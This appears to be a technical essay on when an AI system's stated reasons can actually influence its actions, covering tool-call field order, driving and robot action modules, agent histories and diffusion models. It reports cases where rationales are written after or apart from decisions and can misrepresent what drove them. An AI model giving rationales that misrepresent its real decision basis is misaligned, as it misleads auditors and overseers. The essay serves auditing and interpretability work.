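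The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer option that enforces a developer-supplied schema. On the letter task, the model scored 86.07% with the enforced schema, compared with 76.00% in JSON mode and 83.11% in free text. On school mathematics problems, free text scored highest at 94.57%, followed by the enforced schema at 91.71% and JSON mode at 86.95%. Field order may account for part of the difference, but the options also differ in how they restrict the output. These models are old now, and the practical lesson is to check the output itself.

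Enforcing a schema can also create a label-first system by accident. The software allows only tokens that fit the schema, so if "verdict" is the first field, a model that would otherwise have started with an analysis has to print a verdict first. Villuri and colleagues found their position effect by forcing a verdict in this way.

A finished JSON object is poor evidence of the order in which the model wrote its fields. The JSON standard treats fields as unordered, and some programs sort them alphabetically when saving. Sorting would put "reason" ahead of "verdict" and "selected_response", so two systems that write the label first would appear to write the reason first. An auditor should record the raw text as it arrives, using the exact model and output mode used in production, and note which field name comes first. The test is worth repeating after an update, since a provider may change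 how it handles the order.

### A tool call, token by token

A tool call is structured output that makes something happen. Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds, send replacements or pass a case to a member of staff. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the model prints:

`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "reason": "kettle arrived broken", "amount": 35}}`

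The table divides the call into pieces in the order of generation. Real tokens are often smaller, so "issue_refund" might take three or four.

| Piece | Text | Can the "reason" text affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"name": "` | No |
| 2 | `issue_refund` | No |
| 3 | `", "arguments": {"order_id": "` | No |
| 4 | `4471` | No |
| 5 | `", "reason": "` | No |
| 6 | `kettle arrived broken` | This is the reason |
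| 7 | `", "amount": ` | Yes |
| 8 | `35` | Yes |
| 9 | `}}` | Yes |

By the time the model writes the reason, it has already chosen a refund over a replacement and selected order 4471, but it has not set the amount. If an engineer stops the model after piece 6, changes the reason to "lid slightly scratched" and lets it continue, the model might print 10 instead of 35. It might also add another argument before closing the call. The reason can therefore affect the size of the refund but not the decision to give one.

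The shop's software normally waits for the complete call before running it. An approval rule or an employee can then still block the refund based on the stated reason, even though that reason had no part in the model's choice of tool.

For the reason to be able to influence the choice, the model has to write the reason first. The developer can have the model write a sentence before the call, or offer a single tool called "act" whose arguments are "reason", "operation" and "details", in that order. With only one tool, the tool name doesn't indicate which operation the model will choose, and the model selects the operation after writing the reason. Even so, the model's hidden state may already determine the choice before it writes the reason.

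### Hidden reasoning before the call

Current models often write a passage of reasoning before the call, which the user may never see. Call this passage h and the customer's message and other input x. Let n be the tool name, a the arguments before the reason, r the "reason" field and b the arguments after it. The model generates them in sequence:

p(h, n, a, r, b | x) = p(h | x) · p(n | x, h) · p(a | x, h, n) · p(r | x, h, n, a) · p(b | x, h, n, a, r)

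The field r is an input only to the last factor, while h is an input to every factor after the first. Suppose the hidden passage contains the sentence "The kettle arrived broken, so a refund is due", and the field repeats "kettle arrived broken". Editing the hidden sentence might change the choice of tool, but editing the field cannot. The stated reason may still be a fair account of what led to the refund, because it repeats earlier text that could have influenced that choice.

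The field may also be a selective copy of the hidden passage. If the passage is mostly about the customer's threat to post a bad review, and the field mentions only the broken kettle, someone who reads only the field will misunderstand what the model was weighing up. These cases look the same in a log that stores only the finished call.

| Text in the log | When the model writes it | Could it influence the choice of tool? |
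|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Before the call | Yes |
| Visible message before the call | After any hidden reasoning, before the call | Yes |
| "reason" argument | After the tool name | No |
| Message after the tool has run | After the call | No |

Some services return a summary of the model's hidden reasoning instead of the original text, and the software may display it above the tool call. The summary describes text that could have influenced the choice, but the model did not read the summary when it made the call. A phrase in the summary may not have been in the original.

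To distinguish these texts, a log should store each one with its type and its position in the raw output, along with the reasoning setting and the number of hidden tokens. If there are no hidden tokens and no visible text before the call, the "reason" field is the first explanation the model wrote in that turn. If there are any hidden tokens, the field may repeat earlier reasoning, and an auditor needs the hidden passage to check. Timestamps can't replace positions, because a service may deliver the hidden passage, or a summary of it, after the call even though the model generated the passage first.

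## Checking the order in robots and cars with a separate action module

In a tool call, the action is part of the text, so the order of the fields shows which words could have influenced the action. But in many robots and cars, a language model now writes the rationale and a separate module, the action expert, computes the movement as a list of numbers. An auditor then has to find out which of the language model's internal states the expert reads.

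The action expert does not always receive the written reasoning as input. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as chains of modules that pass guidance along until the last one produces a movement, and it counts written reasoning as one kind of guidance. That description fits some systems well, but in others the text is generated on a separate branch that does not feed into the movement.

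### How an action expert produces a movement

In such a system, a language model called the backbone takes in camera images, an instruction and often a record of recent motion, and may then write text. The action module, called the expert, starts with one random number for each value in the planned movement and refines these numbers over several steps.

Developers usually train the expert by flow matching. They take a recorded movement a and random noise ε, and mix them:

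a(s) = s · a + (1 − s) · ε,

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). From the mixture, the input x and, in some designs, the rationale r, the expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. At run time it starts from noise and repeatedly applies

a(s + δ) = a(s) + δ · v(a(s), x, r),

where v is its prediction and δ is the step size. Suppose the right value for braking is −2 and the random starting value is 1. A perfect prediction is then −3, so each step of size 0.2 subtracts 0.6, and after five steps the value has gone from 1 to −2. The expert makes a new prediction at every step, so a rationale that it can read may influence all of them.

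In Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, each layer of the expert attends to its own action tokens and to the full key-value cache of the matching backbone layer, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026).

### Which positions the expert may read

The backbone's causal mask prevents later text from changing the cache entries for the images and instruction. Given the same starting noise, an expert that reads only those entries therefore produces the same movement whatever text follows, but an expert that also reads the text's entries may produce a different movement.

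A second mask determines which of these cases applies by controlling what the expert attends to. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models in *TacitVLA* that differ only in whether this mask lets the expert attend to the reasoning.

Some systems have no separate action module. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), a robot model writes out its plan and what it has noticed in the scene, then continues the same sequence with action tokens. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an older driving system with the opposite order, in which a text generator receives the controller's finished commands. The table compares these layouts with others that Lu and colleagues review.

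| Layout | Example | Can the text affect the action it accompanies? |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens, then action tokens | Embodied chain-of-thought | Yes |
| Text, then an expert that reads the text positions | Alpamayo-R1 | Yes |
| Text and action computed separately from the same context | TacitVLA on tasks that need memory | No, but it can affect later actions |
| Action, then text | Kim and colleagues' driving model | No |
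| Text in training, none at run time | π0.5 with its text step switched off | There is no text |
| Slow backbone, fast controller | Figure AI's Helix | Only if the text was ready in time and the controller reads it |

"Yes" means that a route exists, and the model may still make little use of it.

The last two rows can mislead an auditor who knows only how the developers trained the model. π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, can name its next subtask before it moves, but developers can also run it without that step. A captioned demonstration video may therefore show a different configuration from the one used in a customer's warehouse. In a slow-fast design, the controller issues several movements for each output of the backbone, and that output is based on an earlier observation. If a person steps in front of the robot, it may stop before the backbone has finished a sentence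 about the person. That sentence could not have caused the stop, even if both have the same timestamp to the nearest second. The backbone may also send the controller a vector instead of words, so the auditor has to check what the controller receives as well as when.

### Alpamayo-R1, step by step

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first open model in NVIDIA's family, which the company later renamed Alpamayo 1. The model is trained on sequences in the order

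[images, recent motion, reasoning, trajectory],

where each item depends on everything before it. At run time the software goes through four stages, which take 99 milliseconds in all on the graphics processor that NVIDIA used.

1. An encoder turns the camera images into tokens (3.43 ms).
2. The backbone processes these and the other inputs and fills its key-value cache (16.54 ms).
3. The backbone writes the reasoning, which adds to the cache (70 ms for 40 tokens).
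4. The expert reads the cache for the images, the recent motion and the reasoning, and refines noise into a plan in five steps (8.75 ms).

The expert's final output is a plan of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, which a formula for vehicle motion converts into a path. The system executes this path, and the numbers behind it can depend on the reasoning. Lower-level controllers follow the path and typically smooth it, but they take only the path as input, not the text. The procedure used for EvolveNav therefore clearly puts the commit point for the path at the last refinement step, after the rationale has been generated.

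At run time, nothing comes between the reasoning and the expert, as the second row of the table shows. The caption of the paper's architecture diagram could mislead readers on this point, because it describes the expert as converting "discrete trajectory tokens" into a path, which suggests that the backbone first writes out its own trajectory. NVIDIA did train the backbone to predict 128 such tokens after the reasoning. But according to the section on training, the model does not use them at run time, and the cached sequence that the expert reads contains only the images, motion and reasoning. Generating the tokens one by one would also have taken 222 ms.

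Alpamayo's prompt is weaker evidence of the order. The prompt quoted in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) requests the reasoning first and the trajectory second, but a model may not follow its prompt, and the expert doesn't write its trajectory as text at all. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, is more useful because it shows how the software connects the parts. The backbone generates its language output, and the expert then uses the backbone's cache.

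The expert can also read the cache entries for the images directly, so it need not rely on the text. *VLADriveBench* (2026) likewise describes the action module as attending to visual features alongside the cache that contains the text, and replaces the text to measure how much the trajectory depends on it. If the reasoning mentions a red light and the car stops, the expert may have relied on the sentence, on the image of the light, or on both.

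### Agreement between the text and the trajectory

This layout shows that the expert had access to the reasoning text, but not that it followed it. NVIDIA's own measurements suggest that it often did not, at least before further training. NVIDIA therefore claims more than the layout can support when it describes the trace as giving insight into why the model made a decision, and when its *LLM Info*, a fact sheet about the models, calls driving decisions "inspectable and auditable".

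The researchers scored agreement automatically. They converted each predicted trajectory into simple manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended behaviour from the text, and gave a score of 1 if the two matched in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. After the first round of training on reasoning, the average score was 0.62. In one example, the text described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. Text that could not be parsed with the matching rules also scored 0, which may account for some of the zeros.

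The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The table shows reasoning quality, which a large reasoning model graded from 0 to 5, and path error, which is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Rewards used | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round of training only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
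| Reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Reasoning quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Reasoning quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the text but made it match the trajectory less closely. Text that a grader rates highly can therefore be a poor guide to the movement, even when the model wrote it before generating the trajectory.

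The rise to 0.85 is harder to interpret. The agreement reward is the same whether the trajectory comes to follow the text or the text comes to predict a trajectory that the model would have produced from the images anyway. The text influences the trajectory only in the first case, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the discrete trajectory tokens make this kind of reinforcement learning easier, but the car follows the expert's trajectory, so an auditor should measure agreement on the expert's output.

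The training explanations were written with knowledge of what the driver did. Human annotators first marked the relevant objects in two seconds of video. They then watched the next six seconds, picked out the driver's first decision and explained it using only what they had marked. This restriction keeps the explanations from citing events that had not happened yet, but the annotators still knew the decision they were explaining, as did those in the collection of Camburu and colleagues. For the automatic labels, a language model received the car's recorded trajectory. Alpamayo learned to generate these justifications before the decision instead of after it. They can therefore still influence the expert, but they record what an observer found relevant, which may differ from why the driver acted.

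The later models Alpamayo 1.5 and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super also generate the reasoning before sampling trajectories, according to the NVIDIA fact sheet, and NVIDIA (2026) has extended the backbone-and-expert design to humanoids and other robots. The smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge, intended to run inside the car, generates reasoning only when it is needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). On the remaining calls, the expert receives no new text. A dashboard that kept displaying the last sentence would then show it alongside movements computed without it, unless the software also fed the old text back in.

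### A single vector between text and action

Some designers have tried to make the action depend on the reasoning by narrowing the connection. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, describes a robot model whose backbone writes how it expects the scene to change and how the robot should move. The software takes the hidden state h at the end of this text and computes

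z = P(h),

where P is a learned conversion. A generator then produces a video of the expected future and the robot's next movements together, by refining noise under the guidance of z. The paper calls z "the only interface" through which the generator has access to the backbone's understanding and reasoning.

The text can therefore affect the action, because changing an early word changes the later hidden states and with them z. The action also depends on the generator's video stream, because the action tokens attend to the video tokens. This stream includes the frames that the robot has already observed, kept free of noise, so information about the position of an apple can travel from the camera frame to the arm without passing through z. "The only interface" is accurate for the backbone's reasoning, but not for everything the robot sees.

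Closing that second path would still not make the action depend only on the words, because the hidden state at the end of the text comes from attention to all earlier positions, including the images. Suppose the robot writes "pick up the apple" in two scenes, with the apple three centimetres further left in one. The words are identical, but h and z can differ, and the arm needs that difference to reach the apple.

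The vector z has ample room for details that the text leaves out. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so a 40-token text conveys fewer than 700 bits. A vector of 2,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 32,000. Training adjusts z to reduce errors in the text, the video and the movements, so it favors storing a detail that improves the movements whether or not the text mentions it.

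In Alpamayo too, each cached entry at a text position reflects the images as well as the word there. NVIDIA prevented the expert's errors from adjusting the backbone, but the backbone also learned to predict the discrete trajectory tokens from the positions before them, so its training favored storing useful details about the path in the reasoning positions. Testing the words alone would require a new model that receives the sentence but not the image, much like the separate label network that Camburu and colleagues built. Few robots could work that way unless the text gave exact positions.

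In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) use a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. It produces a series of these vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, before it generates a movement. They removed connections that would have let the movement bypass the vectors, and during training a second copy of the model had to predict the right movement with the help of the first copy's vectors. The model never turns the vectors into text, so a human auditor has nothing to read even if they are important for the action. Even with those connections removed, the formula for the action includes the observation and the instruction as well as the vectors.

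### Progress and events in LM-X

In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) connect explanation and control through predictions instead of sentences. Their robot model estimates how well the task is going, predicts the movement that leads to the next significant event, such as closing the gripper on an object, and then generates the detailed action. They describe this as making explanation part of control "rather than a post-hoc description".

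The progress estimate, called return-to-go, is based on the number of steps left in a successful run, with a large penalty for failure. It rises towards zero as the robot nears completion. The event prediction covers up to 60 steps, and the final action covers 30. A third output, the variance, indicates the model's uncertainty about the movement. An operator could watch all three on a screen, but the action expert doesn't receive them all.

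| Signal | What the operator can see | What the action expert receives |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | An estimate as a number | The same estimate |
| Next event | The predicted movement up to that event | The event module's hidden state |
| Uncertainty | The variance of the action | Nothing, because the expert produces the variance itself |

The progress estimate is the easiest to test. An engineer could lower the number, keep everything else fixed and see whether the robot moves differently. Changing the displayed event prediction would have no effect, because the action expert reads the underlying hidden state instead. That hidden state may contain details that the predicted movement doesn't show, just as z may contain more than Pelican-Unify's text. Lou and colleagues call the variance a diagnostic output. It didn't affect the actions in the reported runs, because the robot always followed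 the average prediction.

The action expert also directly receives the backbone's representation of the scene and the robot's joint positions. If the event prediction points to the wrong object and the arm then moves to that object, a faulty choice of subgoal is a plausible cause of the arm's error, but both errors could come from the same misread image. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that "causal attribution requires intervention experiments".

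In a smaller trial on five simulated tasks, the version trained with all three signals from the start succeeded in 79.6% of runs, compared with 63.6% for a version without them and 72.8% for one trained with them only in a later stage. As with EvolveNav's ablations, these models were trained differently, so the gain may not come from the signals passed along at run time.

### Driving systems that describe their own actions

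Kim and colleagues worked on a car whose text could not affect its controls, and tried to make the text informative anyway. Like Hendricks and colleagues, they distinguished introspective explanations from justifications, which they called rationalisations.

The controller receives video frames and measurements such as the car's speed. It assigns an attention weight to each region of the image, combines the regions according to these weights, and predicts the acceleration and the change of course. The researchers trained the controller first and then froze it. A second network receives the predicted commands and writes a description with a reason, such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Because the controller is frozen and takes no text as input, the second network cannot affect the driving during its own training or on the road.

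Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which parts of the image the text generator uses.

- With strong alignment, it works directly from the image features that the controller had already weighted.
- With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights, and training penalises it when they differ from the controller's. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.
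- For rationalisation, it has its own weights and no such penalty.

In one scene, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The aligned versions gave a reason such as the car in front moving slowly, while the rationalising version missed that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right. All three versions were given the controller's commands, so the difference came from which parts of the scene they attended to.

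To train and test the system, the researchers collected explanations for 77 hours of dashcam video. Annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing and why. The researchers compared the system's explanations with the annotators' using CIDEr-D, a score for shared word sequences, and asked people to judge 250 of the system's explanations. They counted an explanation as correct if at least two of three judges rated it correct.

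| Version | CIDEr-D (best setting) | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Human judges rated the three versions almost equally. With 250 explanations, each percentage has a standard error of about three points. The strongly aligned version, which is tied most closely to the controller, scored lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could appear, such as a stop sign, and that this causes errors in the generated text when nothing is there. If so, judges can mark down an explanation for accurately reflecting the controller's attention.

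Neither measure tests whether the explanation is true of the controller. The reference texts came from people watching other people drive, and Kim and colleagues describe these texts as rationalisations. A high score means the car's explanation resembles what an observer would have written.

The attention weights are also an imperfect guide to which regions influenced the command. A region with zero weight cannot have influenced it through the attention mechanism, but a region with a high weight may not have influenced it either. In earlier work, a filter that kept only the regions with a causal effect on the controller's output removed about 60% of the strongly highlighted pixels. Kim and colleagues left this filtering for later work, so even their aligned explanations may be based partly on regions that had no effect on the driving.

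## Routes by which later text can still affect an action

Many systems take their own earlier text as input, unlike the driving controller that Kim and colleagues built. Text written after an action cannot change that action, but it can change later actions if it feeds into the computation that produces them. It can also change a move that has only been proposed, if the system selects among or revises its proposals before carrying one out.

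### Reasons kept in the history

An agent that acts repeatedly gets a new prompt for each decision. Suppose that at step t it outputs an action a(t) and then a rationale r(t), after which the environment returns an observation o(t+1). If the software adds everything to the history, the agent draws its next action from

p(a(t+1) | x, o(1), a(1), r(1), …, o(t), a(t), r(t), o(t+1)),

where x is the original instruction. The rationale r(t) was not an input to a(t), but it is an input to a(t+1).

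For example, a robot might have to leave a building. Its prompt contains the instruction, the current camera image and the text of earlier steps, and the robot always writes its move before its reason.

| Step | Camera image | Move | Reason, written after the move | Earlier reasons in the prompt, if kept | Earlier reasons, if stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor plan on a wall | Turn left | "The exit is the second door on the right" | None | None |
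| 2 | Unmarked door on the right | Go forward | "This is the first door, so the exit is the next one" | Step 1 | None |
| 3 | Unmarked door on the right | Turn right | "This is the second door" | Steps 1 and 2 | None |

After step 1, an engineer changes "second door" to "first door" in the stored reason. The robot has already turned left, so the edit can't affect that move. But at step 2 it may turn right through the wrong door, which would show that the stored reason for step 1 influenced the action at step 2. If the software removes old reasons from the prompt, the edit doesn't change the prompt at step 2. The robot may still choose the correct door, but the reason for step 1 cannot have helped it.

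To keep a reason from affecting later actions, the software has to remove it before the next decision. If the software keeps only the latest reason, the reason for step 1 is gone by step 3, but the reason for step 2 has already carried forward content from step 1's reason. Deleting a reason from the key-value cache can also leave traces, because the model attended to that reason when it computed any later entries that remain in the cache.

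Researchers can check whether the rationale from step t reaches the next step by capturing the exact prompt for step t+1 and searching it for that rationale. EvolveNav's prompt represents earlier steps as numerical features, and DV-VLN's history consists of past actions, so neither design passes a rationale to the next step. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives only a map of its current surroundings and whether it holds a key, so its earlier reasoning can't reach a later decision as text either.

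Software that removes hidden reasoning from the history may keep the tool call, including its "reason" argument. The words "kettle arrived broken" came too late to affect the choice of a refund, but they may be in the prompt when the model decides whether to also send a replacement. If the shop saves them in the customer's record, they could influence a different agent a week later.

### What happens when software removes old reasoning

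Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured this route in a small file system where an agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from earlier events. The researchers kept all observations and commands in the prompt and varied only whether the agent's past reasoning stayed there. The agent wrote this reasoning before the action in the same turn, but by the next decision it is earlier text, as a reason written after the action would be.

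They took 400 saved decisions for each of two models and counted commands that would move or delete a locked file.

| Model | Reasons before the current action? | Violations, past reasoning removed | Violations, past reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 39 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 4 | 3 |

Old reasoning had a large effect when the model chose its command directly, but little when it reasoned afresh. An agent that acts first and explains afterwards is closer to the direct case, unless it also has hidden reasoning before the action. The direct agents improved partly because they were more cautious, attempting fewer moves when they had their old reasoning. In longer, sixteen-turn episodes, keeping the old reasoning helped even a Qwen3-8B agent that reasoned at every step, reducing the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

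Old text can also mislead a model. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and a later event then locked it. When acting directly, Qwen3-8B tried to move the newly locked file in 10 cases without the notes and in 31 with them. An investigator who examined only the reasoning next to the bad command could miss the earlier note that contributed to it.

Mouseli and Moayedi point out that Qwen's standard chat templates remove past reasoning blocks but keep the visible replies. In the runs that supplied the 400 decisions, most replies contained a short reasoning note (72% of turns for one model and 83% for the other), so a developer who believes the software has stripped the reasoning may be wrong.

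Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted past reasoning from a running agent while keeping its actions, tool calls and observations. On 80 coding, office, security and web tasks, deleting all of it raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8. But deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised it to 68.0, so the gain is a poor measure of how much the old reasoning mattered. Once a deletion changes one action, the agent receives different observations, and its later actions increasingly differ from those in the run without deletions.

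Their tests from fixed saved states are more informative. With the full history, the agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules. Keeping only the latest reasoning gave the same score, deleting only the latest reasoning reduced it to 0.760, and deleting all the reasoning reduced it to 0.675. In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing the later reasoning made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that old reasoning matters most while it is the only reliable record of something the agent has worked out. In the corridor example, the floor plan is out of view by step 2, so the reason written for step 1 is the only record of where the exit is.

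The effect of keeping past reasoning on overall performance varies with the task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it improved reasoning models by about 2–5% on a multi-turn tool-calling test. An auditor investigating one action should restore the state saved just before it, edit the old rationale and see whether the next action changes.

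### Choosing among candidates

Some systems generate several candidate actions and choose one before anything moves. Suppose candidate k consists of an action a(k) followed by a reason r(k). The reason can't change a(k), but it can affect whether the system carries out a(k) if the selection rule is

k* = the candidate with the highest score S(x, a(k), r(k)).

If the score is S(x, a(k)), the reason does not influence the selection. Whether or not the score includes the reason, the action is committed when a candidate is selected. Beam search ranks whole outputs, so it can also let the reason affect the action, without a separate verifier.

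DV-VLN, the navigator with two kinds of verification question, appears to score candidate actions without using the reasons. In the method Li and colleagues describe, the verifier receives the instruction, the past actions, descriptions of the current views and the candidate action. In one example, the correct move, B, passed seven of eight checks, and the wrong move, D, passed one of eight. The reasons still influence which actions the model proposes, because DV-VLN writes them first. If a developer reversed that order, the reasons would not affect the current move. However, the paper's review of earlier work describes the true-or-false question as "given the navigational CoT", so an auditor should confirm the inputs in the verifier's actual prompt.

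A verifier that reads the reasons may favor the candidate with the most persuasive ones, even if the model wrote them to justify an action it had already chosen. To test for this, an engineer can swap the reasons between candidates without changing the actions and see whether the verifier's selection changes.

Retries are a cruder form of selection. If a "reason" field contains a stray quotation mark that makes the JSON invalid, the software may discard the whole call and ask for another. The second call may name a different tool, in which case the punctuation in the text has changed the action. A log that stores only successful calls won't show this.

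### Revising a proposal

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, describe a driving model from NVIDIA and UCLA that can revise its own plan before the car follows it. The model first writes a sequence of "meta-actions", such as accelerate, turn left or keep lane, with times covering the next 6.4 seconds. The next word it generates is either "Action:", which leads straight to the trajectory, or "Thinking:", which leads to a longer sequence:

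first meta-actions → reasoning → revised meta-actions → trajectory.

For example, a driving model might first plan to accelerate towards an intersection. It then writes why that would be unsafe, changes the plan to slowing down and yielding, and generates a trajectory. A log that ended right after the reasoning would look like a decision followed by an explanation, but the model can still use that reasoning for the revised plan and the trajectory. The commit point is at the end of the trajectory, whichever word the model chose after its first plan.

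The training data encourage the model to use this route. Peng and colleagues looked for scenes where the model drove badly with its own meta-actions but better with the correct ones. A larger model then explained what was wrong with the original plan and how to change it. The trained model's trajectories were up to 17.6% more accurate than those of a trajectory-only version, and 9% more accurate than those of a version with meta-actions but no revision. These versions were trained differently, so the gains don't show how much the car relies on the written criticism at run time. An engineer could test that by keeping the first plan fixed, replacing the criticism and having the model regenerate the rest.

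### Diffusion language models

The argument from printed order assumes that a model writes from left to right. A masked diffusion language model works differently. It starts with a fixed number of blank positions, known as masks, and fills them over many steps:

1. The network reads the prompt and the whole output area, including the blanks, and predicts a token for every blank.
2. The sampling rule keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, wherever they are in the text.
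3. The remaining positions stay blank, and the network runs again with the new tokens in view.

Attention runs in both directions, so a word near the end can influence the prediction for a blank near the beginning. A reasoning word at position j can influence an answer at position i, even if the answer comes first on the page, but only if the word appears before τ(i), the step after which position i no longer changes. The blanks also have hidden states, so partly formed reasoning may influence the answer before any of the reasoning's words appear. Editing the finished words would not test that influence.

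In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to print the answer before the reasoning on arithmetic problems whose numbers were hidden in a long passage. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, fixed its answer to a simple sum after about 10 of 256 steps, and its answer to the hardest formula, (X − Y × Z) × W, after about 203. The model was less confident in the harder answers, so the sampling rule filled other positions first. When the researchers forced the model to fill positions from left to right, it fixed both kinds of answer within about 14 steps.

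Printing the answer first reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 69.0% to 57.3%. It reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, from 91.8% to 29.4%. Late answers were not necessarily correct, since LLaDA got only 1 of the 109 hardest problems right.

Conversely, reasoning printed before an answer can be generated after it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, tracked when each output position became final on competition mathematics problems. With 512 output positions, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before the typical reasoning word in 73.9% of responses. About 77% of the reasoning positions became final after the answer, so the model filled in most of the derivation after fixing the conclusion it appears to lead to. With 1,024 positions, the share fell to 2%. For Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right one, the share was only 1–2% at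 every length tested.

| Model and task | Share of the process completed when the answer became final |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, answer printed first, simple sum | 4% |
| LLaDA-8B, answer printed first, hardest formula | 79% |
| LLaDA-8B, competition mathematics, reasoning printed first | 23% |
| Dream-7B, competition mathematics, reasoning printed first | 42% |
| LLaDA-8B, multiple choice with a reserved answer slot | 2% |
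| Dream-7B, multiple choice with a reserved answer slot | 0.7% |

The last two rows matter for software that reserves a named field for a decision. In that test, Yeom and colleagues kept the one-letter answer blank until about halfway through. For comparison, they instead delayed a reasoning word that normally becomes final at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA-8B scored 90.0% with the delayed answer and 87.5% with the delayed reasoning word, and Dream-7B scored 69.7% and 55.8%. Delaying the answer therefore improved scores, but the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the visible reasoning and how much from the extra computation.

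The model's predicted answer may also stabilise before the sampler makes it final. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that LLaDA-8B's leading predictions for answer tokens changed less often, and stabilised earlier, than those for reasoning tokens. That study used school mathematics problems, so its results don't contradict Yu and colleagues' finding of late answers on hard formulas.

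Because the timing varies so much, an auditor needs a record of the step at which each position became final in the run being audited. If the sampler can overwrite words it has already filled in, the record must include every change, and the commit point is the last moment when the answer could still have changed.

### Reading the finished text again

As with EvolveNav's cls token, a missing causal mask lets later text affect an action only if the text already exists when the network computes the action. The T5 model that Narang and colleagues trained, for example, processes its input in both directions but generates its output from left to right, so an explanation can't change the label generated before it.

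In a two-pass system, a reason written after the stated action can still affect the action taken. For example, one model might write "turn left, because the exit sign points left", and a second network might then read the whole sentence and produce the steering command. The reason comes after the word "left" but before the steering command.

| Where the second network reads the action from | With a causal mask | Without a causal mask |
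|---|---|---|
| The word "left" | Reason cannot affect it | Reason can affect it |
| The end of the sentence | Reason can affect it | Reason can affect it |

The same applies when one model writes the sentence and then processes it again. An auditor should list every component that receives the completed text and note the position from which the action is taken. A second pass that only checks spelling or stores a summary doesn't matter for the current action unless its output can trigger a change to that action.

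### Asking for an explanation

A request for an explanation comes before the action and may change it. For example, Narang and colleagues put the word "explain" in front of their inputs. Given an input x, the model draws its decision d from p(d | x, e) with the request e, and from p(d | x) without it.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of gambles. Some prompts requested only the choice, some also requested a one-sentence justification, and others a short mathematical one. The type of request affected all the models' choices, but it had a larger effect on conversational models than on models trained for mathematical reasoning. Choices were typically closer to those that maximise the expected payoff when the prompt requested a one-sentence justification than when it requested a mathematical one or none. Changing the request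 also changes the text that the model writes, so if a model justified its choice before stating it, the justification itself could have caused some of the shift.

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), GPT-4's accuracy in labelling documents was 7.9 and 5.0 points higher on two datasets when it had to support its answers with evidence. On three other datasets, the effect was marginal and sometimes negative. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it gave the evidence after the label rather than before. Requiring evidence can therefore accompany more accurate labels even when the evidence comes too late to inform them.

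Three versions of the same decision separate the request from the explanation:

- The prompt doesn't ask for an explanation.
- The prompt asks for one after the action, but the software stops the model as soon as it has written the action.
- The prompt asks for one after the action, and the model writes it.

For a left-to-right model with no later selection or revision, the last two versions give the same action probabilities. Any difference between them and the version without a request is the effect of asking for an explanation. So a team that removes the request to save money may change the system's decisions, even though deleting the explanations from its output would not.

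### An explanation planned in advance

A model may also form part of its coming explanation while it is choosing the action. In the exit-sign example, the hidden state from which the robot predicts "left" may already contain something that will later lead to the words "because the exit sign points left". Call this plan z. The action and the explanation then have a common cause:

z → action, and z → explanation.

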